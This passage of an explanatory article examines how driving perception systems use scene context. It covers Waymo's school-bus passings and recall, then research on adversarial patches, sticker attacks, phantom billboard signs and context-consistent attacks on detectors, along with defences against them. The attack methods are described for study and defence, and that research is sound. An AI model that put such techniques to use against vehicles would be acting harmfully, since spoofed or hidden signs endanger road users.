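According to this account, the car made a wrong decision after it had responded to the bus. Waymo does not blame a missed stop arm or unfamiliar surroundings. The filing covers buses with flashing lights, an extended stop arm or both, so it doesn't specify which signal the car had detected. The fix gives waiting for the bus priority over getting out of its way.

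The filing dates the first known case to 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident. It doesn't name the city, and it describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour, so the two may be separate events. If they were the same event, Waymo's two explanations could both be true. A car that could not detect the stop arm would have been less likely to keep waiting once its software calculated that the car was in the way.

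### Passings after the software update

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. A delayed update may explain some of those five, but not the passings that continued into January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 by then.

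Blad also reports nine incidents in Atlanta since May 2025. Waymo traces the recalled fault to the 20 August release, so any incidents before then must have had another cause.

The best-documented case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car travelling towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

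In this case, a person wrongly answered that the signals were off. The software had asked, which suggests that it had not determined this from its own sensors, although some systems request confirmation even of fairly certain estimates. The recalled fault may not have contributed, because a car with perfect priorities would also have driven on if it had accepted that answer.

Other traffic was a misleading cue, because drivers who keep moving usually indicate that nobody has to stop. Three vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped, and a fourth passed it before the assistant replied. The NTSB does not report that these vehicles influenced the software or the assistant, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

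Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were other passenger vehicles. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the district reduced the number. That total doesn't show whether human drivers or Waymo's vehicles are safer, because human drivers also encounter far more buses.

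Some evidence suggests that Waymo was also examining how its cars recognise the signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company met the Austin school district in December 2025 to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo might have collected such data because its cars were misreading the lights, or as a precaution, so the meeting doesn't establish why the cars failed to stop.

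In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, a period that includes the summer holidays. NHTSA aims to identify what led to the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, but the cause is still unknown as of early December.

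### Not seen, not applicable or wrongly decided

A car might pass an extended stop arm for any of three reasons. It may have failed to detect the arm or to recognise that it was extended. It may have detected the arm but judged that it applied only to other traffic, which would often be correct on a road with a central reservation, where many states exempt oncoming drivers. Or it may have recognised that the arm was extended and applied to the car, but still given priority to something else.

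Waymo's account of the Atlanta incident is consistent with the car not seeing the stop arm, while the recall filing describes a wrong decision. None of the documents describes a car that detected an extended stop arm and judged that it applied to other vehicles, but the causes of the later incidents are unknown, so this could have happened in one or more of them.

Failures can also occur together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo's later recall over freeway construction zones, gives the cause as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

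Engineers with access to the software could distinguish between the explanations by replaying the sensor data from an incident and correcting one step at a time. They would first tell the software that the stop arm is extended. If the car still drove on, they would add that the arm applies to this car, and finally they would force the planner to prioritise waiting.

| Correction in the replay | Arm not seen | Arm judged not to apply | Wrong decision |
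|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Arm reported as extended | Waits | Drives on | Drives on |
| Arm also reported as applying to this car | Waits | Waits | Drives on |
| Waiting also given priority | Waits | Waits | Waits |

Because the corrections accumulate, the first one that makes the car wait identifies only the last step that failed, and engineers could miss an earlier failure. For example, a car that had missed the arm and also had the wrong priorities would wait only after the final correction. Engineers would therefore have to check the recorded output of each step too. For the January incident, they could also replay the drive with the assistant's answer changed to "Yes".

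This procedure works only on software with separate steps. With an end-to-end driving model, researchers would have to edit the images or the network's internal activity instead, as Gagvani and colleagues did.

Confirming that a car had not detected the arm would not establish whether context was the reason, because the lights might have been too dim or another vehicle might have blocked the view. To test context, researchers could park a bus on a closed track and present the same arm, at the same distance and angle, beside a junction and on a straight stretch of road. They could then repeat the test in both places with the arm on a plain post. If the car detected the arm at the junction but not on the straight road, the surroundings would be the likely reason. If it detected the arm on the post but not on the bus, the bus itself would be interfering.

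### Too little weight on context, and too much

The billboard and the misplaced turn signs led to opposite errors. The car apparently gave the surroundings too little weight, while the experienced drivers gave their expectations too much. The table extends the invented highway example to show how the effects of these errors differ. It adds a half-hidden octagon with a likelihood ratio of 2,000, and a network in which the surroundings shift the log-odds twice as far from the average as they should.

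| Influence of the surroundings | Red fragment on the highway | Half-hidden octagon on the highway | Clear octagon on the highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Correct | 2% | 67% | 99% |
| Double | Under 0.1% | 5% | 70% |

Whether the car should brake also depends on the cost of each mistake. Braking is worthwhile when

probability of a sign > cost of a false stop ÷ (cost of a false stop + cost of a missed sign)

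If missing a sign is nine times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should brake when the probability of a stop sign is above 10%. The network that ignores context would brake for every red fragment on the highway, although 98% of them are not stop signs. The network that doubles the effect of context would still brake for a clear octagon, but it would drive past a half-hidden one, although two out of three of these are real stop signs, including some that road workers may be holding.

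If missing a stop sign does more harm than stopping falsely, that is a reason to brake on weaker evidence. The car should still use the surroundings, because false stops also do harm and can cause rear-end collisions. A cautious design could slow the car on weak evidence of a sign where a junction is likely. It could ignore a clear octagon only when the surroundings contain something specific, such as a billboard's frame, and not just because the location is unusual.

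Passengers are also much more likely to notice a false stop than a missed sign. If the car brakes for a billboard, they feel it and can look for the reason. If it drives past a stop sign without slowing, a passenger who isn't watching the road has nothing to report. The Austin passings were discovered largely because the school buses carry cameras that record vehicles going past. A company that relies on passenger complaints will therefore hear more about false stops than about missed signs. If its engineers respond by training the network to discount octagons in unusual places, they may reduce the complaints but cause the cars to miss more signs.

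## Attacks through the surroundings, and defences

A billboard that shows a stop sign can fool a car by accident, but someone could also arrange a sign's surroundings deliberately. By changing the context, an attacker can change how a network detects an object without touching the object. Engineers can also use context to notice an attack, because a false sign often doesn't suit the place where it appears. Some defences therefore reduce a network's use of context, while others add a check based on context.

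### A patch in the corner of the image

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, studied patches that make a detector miss objects of a chosen class. They tested YOLOv2, a detector that processes the whole image in one pass. The patch was always in the top-left corner and covered less than 6% of the image. They used only images in which it didn't overlap any object of the chosen class. They adjusted the patch's pixels on half of the images to lower the detector's score for that class, then measured the effect on the other half.

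Average precision over 20 everyday classes fell from 76.9 to 56.2 out of 100. For aeroplanes it fell from 79.3 to 29.7, while for dining tables it barely changed. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, average precision fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians.

The pattern in the patch caused the 20-point drop, as covering the corner had little effect by itself. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, a white square, random noise or an unrelated object in the same corner changed the average by no more than 0.3 points. The pattern could affect objects elsewhere because YOLOv2's receptive fields cover the whole image. Rosenfeld and colleagues' elephant disturbed the detection of other objects in a similar way, but by chance, whereas here a program searched for the most damaging pattern it could find. The 20-point drop is therefore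 weak evidence of how much ordinary surroundings affect YOLOv2.

Saha and colleagues pasted the patches into digital images, so they did not test whether a printed patch would still work as a car approached and the light changed. Attacks that work on public detectors can also fail on commercial cars, as most of the stickers did in the tests on four production models.

### The cost of limiting context

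Saha and colleagues then tried to make YOLOv2 depend less on context. One version used windows only one position wide in its later layers, which kept its receptive fields small. They trained another on images with objects pasted in from unrelated photographs. A third kept the original design but added a penalty during training. For each detected object, the method calculates how much a small change at each position in an intermediate layer would affect the object's score. It scales these influences so that they add up to 1, then adds this term to the training loss:

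penalty = −(share of the influence that comes from inside the object's box)

If 60% of the influence comes from inside the box, the penalty is −0.6. It reaches its minimum of −1 when all the influence comes from inside, so training pushes the network to rely on the object itself.

The researchers made new patches for each version, so the results show how well each one resists an attack designed for it.

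| Version of YOLOv2 | Average precision without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Small windows in the later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Trained with out-of-context objects | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Trained with the penalty | 76.1 | 64.8 |

The small windows made the patch harmless but lowered performance on ordinary images by 17 points. Not all of that drop comes from losing context, because smaller windows also reduce the network's capacity and make large objects harder to recognise. The penalty lowered performance on ordinary images by less than 1 point and cut the patch's damage from 20.6 points to 11.3, so the surroundings still had considerable influence.

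The penalty's effect also varied by class. Average precision on ordinary images fell by 5.1 points for potted plants and 3.3 for bottles, but rose by 2.5 for buses. Potted plants and bottles were the two hardest classes for the original detector, which fits the odds calculation, in which context matters most when the object itself gives little evidence. The test sets for single classes were small, so these differences are uncertain. If the pattern is real, the penalty would probably reduce precision on distant stop signs by more than the average, but Saha and colleagues did not test traffic signs.

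### Signs that appear for less than a second

A system that ignores context is open to a different attack. *bAdvertisement* (2022) found that the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance device, ignored the colour and context of traffic signs and accepted one printed in an advertisement as real.

Nassi and colleagues at Ben Gurion University had already fooled driver-assistance systems with signs that appeared only briefly. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* describes how, in 2020, they made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car in the middle of the road by inserting a few frames of a stop sign into a billboard's video. An image lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one lasting an eighth of a second was enough to make a Mobileye device give the driver a false alert. In separate tests, a projected pedestrian made the Tesla brake.

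A car could defend against these attacks by ignoring signs that appear only briefly, but it might then miss a real sign that is visible for half a second between two lorries, and an attacker who controls a billboard could show the image for longer. If the car has spatial memorization, a brief detection could also affect it after the image has gone. These tests used Tesla hardware from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current Teslas.

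The researchers' defence, GhostBusters, uses four small networks to check whether a detected sign is real. The networks separately examine the sign's light, context, surface and depth. For example, a projected sign may be too bright for its surroundings or show the texture of the wall behind it. GhostBusters then combines the four results. On the researchers' data, it achieved a true-positive rate of 0.994 with no false positives.

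Judging the four properties separately could help GhostBusters accept real signs in unusual places. A stop sign in a road worker's hand may be out of context, but its light, surface and depth are normal, so those three judgements could outweigh the one about context. A single network trained to reject projected signs might learn to reject any sign far from a junction. Whether GhostBusters would accept the road worker's sign depends on how it weighs the four judgements and whether its training data included similar cases.

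### Checking whether a label fits the scene

Context can also help detect an attack on a real sign. Stickers on a stop sign can make a detector label it as a speed-limit sign, but the stop line and zebra crossing are still there. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that checks for such contradictions.

They started with Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions of the image and then labels each one. They added a network that passes information among all the regions, and between each region and the whole scene. Gates in this network control how much of that information each region takes in. Each region's features and gate values form its context profile.

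For each class of object, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Each autoencoder is trained only on profiles of unaltered objects, so it reconstructs typical profiles well and unusual ones badly. If stickers make the detector label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the system sends the sign's profile to the speed-limit autoencoder. Few of that autoencoder's training profiles came from places with a zebra crossing and a stop line, so its reconstruction error is large and the system flags the label as suspicious.

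Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN had misclassified. The table shows the share of these signs that each method flagged at a given rate of false alarms on unaltered regions. FeatureSqueeze, the comparison method, doesn't use context to detect attacks.

| Unaltered regions flagged | Full context profile | Region's own features only | FeatureSqueeze |
|---|---|---|---|
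| 0.1% | 54% | 33% | 0% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% | 0% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% | 8% |

The gates help most when false alarms have to be rare. The comparison probably understates the value of context, because the receptive fields of the region's own features already include some of its surroundings.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high for a car. If 1 in 10,000 stop signs had misleading stickers, and the false-alarm rate for regions also applied to signs, the system would flag about ten unaltered signs in every 10,000 and have a 54% chance of flagging the altered one. About 95% of its alarms would be false. An alarm would therefore justify slowing down and checking again, but not ignoring the sign.

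The test also left out one of the hardest cases, a stop sign altered with stickers to look like a yield sign. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose 80 classes include stop signs but not yield signs. Context would give little warning of such an attack, because a yield sign would suit the junction almost as well as a stop sign.

The check can also flag the wrong object. In one picture, an attack made the detector mislabel a horse, but the system flagged the unaltered person beside it. Li and colleagues report that such errors were rare.

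### Making the whole scene consistent

An attacker who knows about such a check can try to change several objects so that their false labels fit together. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, tested this against a simpler check than Li and colleagues' system, one that accepts a list of objects if every pair of labels on it has appeared together in at least one training image.

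Suppose a picture shows a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, and an attacker makes the detector label the crosswalk as a boat. Boats and stop signs never appear together in the training images, so the check flags the combination. If the attacker also gets the stop sign labelled as water, the detector reports a person, a boat and water, which passes the check.

Cai and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the detector gave the chosen object the intended false label and the whole list passed the check. They tested 500 photographs, each with two to six objects. In one set of tests, they designed the attacks on one detector and used them on three others without feedback. Attacks that ignored context succeeded in 14% to 31% of cases, depending on the detector and on how strongly the attack could alter the pixels. Attacks planned to produce a consistent list succeeded in 23% to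 62%.

These attacks changed pixels throughout a digital image. On a street, an attacker would have to alter several objects, and the changes would have to work from many distances and angles. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew which objects appeared together in the detector's training data. They still recommend context checks against simple attacks. Their own check ignored the objects' sizes and positions, but a better one could use that information.

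A false stop sign placed at a junction where the main road has priority already suits its surroundings, so an attacker may not need to change anything else in the scene. The current image might contain nothing suspicious, but a map that records which road has priority, or a comparison with earlier drives, could reveal that the sign is new.

### Comparing two outputs of the same system

Another defence compares two models' outputs for the same image, without considering where signs belong. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) use an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model, which outlines the pixels of each object. An attack on one may not affect the other in the same way.

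The method counts a match when a box and an outlined object overlap enough and have the same label. It divides the number of matches by the number of objects each model found, then combines the two shares:

consistency = 2 × share for detector × share for segmentation ÷ (sum of the two shares)

Suppose the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and six match. The matched shares are 0.6 and 0.75, so the consistency is 0.67. If the consistency falls below a chosen threshold, the system reports an attack.

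Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images. They measured how well the score separated altered images from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best. Surprisingly, pairs with similar designs did best. An attack on one model usually affected the other too, but the two models reported different false objects, which reduced the consistency between them.

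The researchers also designed an attack to fool both models while making their outputs agree. For one pair of models, the average consistency was 0.91 on unaltered images, 0.1 after an attack on the detector alone and 0.52 after the new attack. The defence still achieved a separation score of 0.95 when the researchers set the attack to give agreement a very high priority. Making two models wrong in the same way was harder than making each of them wrong, though attackers may find better methods.

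Chen and colleagues then printed an altered stop sign and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the defence reported the disagreement. The car logged the alert but did not use it to control the driving. This was one demonstration with a sign designed to fool only the detector, so it does not show how often the defence would work on real roads.

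The method compares the models' outputs without checking whether a sign is in a plausible place. Both models could therefore recognise the stop sign on the sheriff's billboard and agree. This weakness becomes an advantage when a road worker holds up a real sign, which a context check might reject. The table shows how the two kinds of check would probably respond.

| Scene | Check for a suitable place | Comparison of two models |
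|---|---|---|
| Stickers make the detector misread a stop sign at a junction | Probably raises an alarm | Raises an alarm if the models disagree |
| Stop sign in a billboard advertisement | Probably raises an alarm | Probably raises no alarm |
| False stop sign at a junction | Probably raises no alarm | Probably raises no alarm |
| Real stop sign in a road worker's hand | May raise a false alarm | Probably raises no alarm |

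### Swapping backgrounds during training

These checks leave the original network's habits unchanged. Engineers can also train a network so that the background no longer predicts the label. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* does this with a method called AutoBackSwap, which creates new training images in three steps:

1. People mark which parts of a few hundred images belong to the object. A small network learns from these examples and separates the object from the background in the rest of the training set.
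2. An image-editing network fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
3. The program resizes, moves and rotates each object, then pastes it onto a randomly chosen background and keeps its original label.

The main test used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 show a landbird on water. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately. They also repeated the training without the two rare combinations.

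| Training method | Worst-group accuracy with rare combinations in training | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An earlier background-editing method with exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Over 92% | 92.2% |

Retraining the last layer works well only if the training data contain exceptions to learn from. AutoBackSwap creates these exceptions. In the imaginary city where every stop sign has a stop line, engineers could use it to paste the signs onto streets without lines.

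The results varied more on other datasets. In the easiest test with four dog breeds, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, about the same as the 89.1% from ordinary training. On computer-generated pictures of four vehicle types, it was 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training. The researchers did not test the method on traffic signs.

The method would be harder to apply to signs. It labels squares of a grid as object or background, and the main experiments used a grid of about 16 by 16. On a camera frame 1,920 pixels wide, each square would be about 120 pixels wide, much larger than a distant sign, so engineers would need a finer grid or a crop around the sign. Labels that fit the sign too tightly could also reduce accuracy. Accuracy on the birds fell sharply when the training labels left out squares that only partly contained the bird, but including too much background did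 much less harm.

They would also have to decide what belongs to the sign. If the pole counts as background, the network learns to manage without it, but if an EXCEPT RIGHT TURN plaque does, the edited image loses information that a driver needs. Random pasting can also put signs in impossible places, such as halfway up a building, which may teach the network to recognise the octagon anywhere but also teaches it to ignore position.

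### Subtracting context inside a planner

Changing the background is harder for an end-to-end planner because the correct path depends on the road. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead try to remove misleading context from the model's internal features. In their example, a planner trained on recordings in which other vehicles brake mostly at intersections may learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one, and may react too slowly when a car brakes elsewhere.

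Their approach starts from a formula for separating the effect of one thing from the effect of its usual setting:

adjusted probability = sum over all settings of (probability in that setting × overall frequency of that setting)

Suppose junctions make up 20% of driving but 80% of the moments when the car ahead brakes. When it brakes, the driver behind slows 95% of the time at junctions and 60% elsewhere. In the recordings, the driver therefore slows in 88% of these moments (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%). Weighting each setting by its share of all driving instead gives 67% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60%). The 88% figure partly reflects how often cars brake at junctions.

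A real planner encounters too many kinds of setting to list, so CausalVAD uses an approximation. Tang and colleagues ran an existing planner, VAD, over its training data and grouped its internal features into a few typical patterns. They then trained a new planner with modules that estimate the part of each feature that these patterns can predict, and subtract it. A learned gate controls how much to subtract, so that the planner keeps useful information. The method assumes that the useful and misleading parts of a feature add together, and the researchers say it doesn't prove that the remainder is causal.

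The perturbation tests compared CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD. They disturbed each planner's inputs or features and measured the average distance between its path and the human driver's.

| Disturbance | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| The car's own speed set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Strongest noise in features of other road users | 0.98 m | 0.63 m |
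| Strongest noise in map features | 2.35 m | 0.86 m |

CausalVAD had a smaller error than VAD-tiny in every test, but it still depended heavily on the correct speed. Without that, both planners' errors were about nine times as large as before. The map test gives better evidence of a change, because the error roughly tripled for VAD-tiny but grew by only 60% for CausalVAD.

Lower sensitivity to noise is not always an improvement. A planner that ignored the map would pass the map test perfectly, but might fail to detect that the road ahead ends. The tests measure how much the planner depends on context, without distinguishing useful from misleading context. The gate has the same limitation because it learns from the original training loss, which rewards any cue that helps match the recorded drivers.

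In Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the planner controls the car, CausalVAD's success rate was 19.4%, compared with 14.2% for VAD-tiny. Tang and colleagues did not test how CausalVAD responds to traffic signs. They ran most of their tests on nuScenes, a dataset whose ten object classes for detection include no traffic signs. The planner's three map classes are lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries.

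### What a network loses without context

Removing context has opposite effects on signs in unusual places and signs that are hard to see. Suppose 1 in 50 of the spots a car examines is at a side-road exit and the rest are on open highway, with the same invented frequencies of stop signs as before. About 0.7% of all spots then have a stop sign, which is the prior for a network that ignores context.

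The table compares that network with one that uses context correctly and one that doubles the effect of context. On the highway, a road worker holds a partly covered octagon, which gives a likelihood ratio of 500. At the side road, leaves hide all of a sign except a scrap of red, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.

| Use of context | Partly covered octagon on the highway | Scrap of red at the side-road exit |
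|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 3% |
| Correct | 33% | 68% |
| Double | 7% | 99% |

With the same 10% braking threshold as before, the network that gives context double weight would drive past the road worker. Removing context fixes that mistake but makes the car drive past the hidden sign. Only the network that correctly uses context brakes for both.

A test that contains only clear signs on unusual backgrounds would not reveal this drawback, because a network that ignores context could score well without ever having to recognise a sign hidden by leaves. The rule that re-ranks a vision transformer's answers by discounting scattered background evidence could have the same drawback. Any test of such a defence should therefore include hidden signs in their usual surroundings, with the results reported separately from those for misplaced signs.

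The drawback is greater when the network is trained to predict whether a sign applies to the car, as in the example of the highway and the access road. If AutoBackSwap pasted the sign from the access road photograph into the highway photograph and kept the label "applies", it would create a mislabelled training example. The method is safe only for labels that depend entirely on the object, such as "this is a stop sign".

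One solution is to have a detector trained on varied backgrounds find possible signs, and a later stage use the road layout and the map to decide whether each one is real and applies to the car. The detector would have to pass on weak detections as well as strong ones. If it discarded the scrap of red because the probability of a sign was only 3%, the later stage could not use the side road to raise that probability to 68%.

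An end-to-end model may have no separate stages to divide the work between, so it would have to learn from its training data when to use context. Engineers could put clearly visible signs on many backgrounds but leave partly hidden signs in their original scenes. The model might then learn to recognise a clearly visible stop sign against any background, and to use the junction as a clue when leaves cover part of the sign. Neither AutoBackSwap nor CausalVAD has tested this combination.
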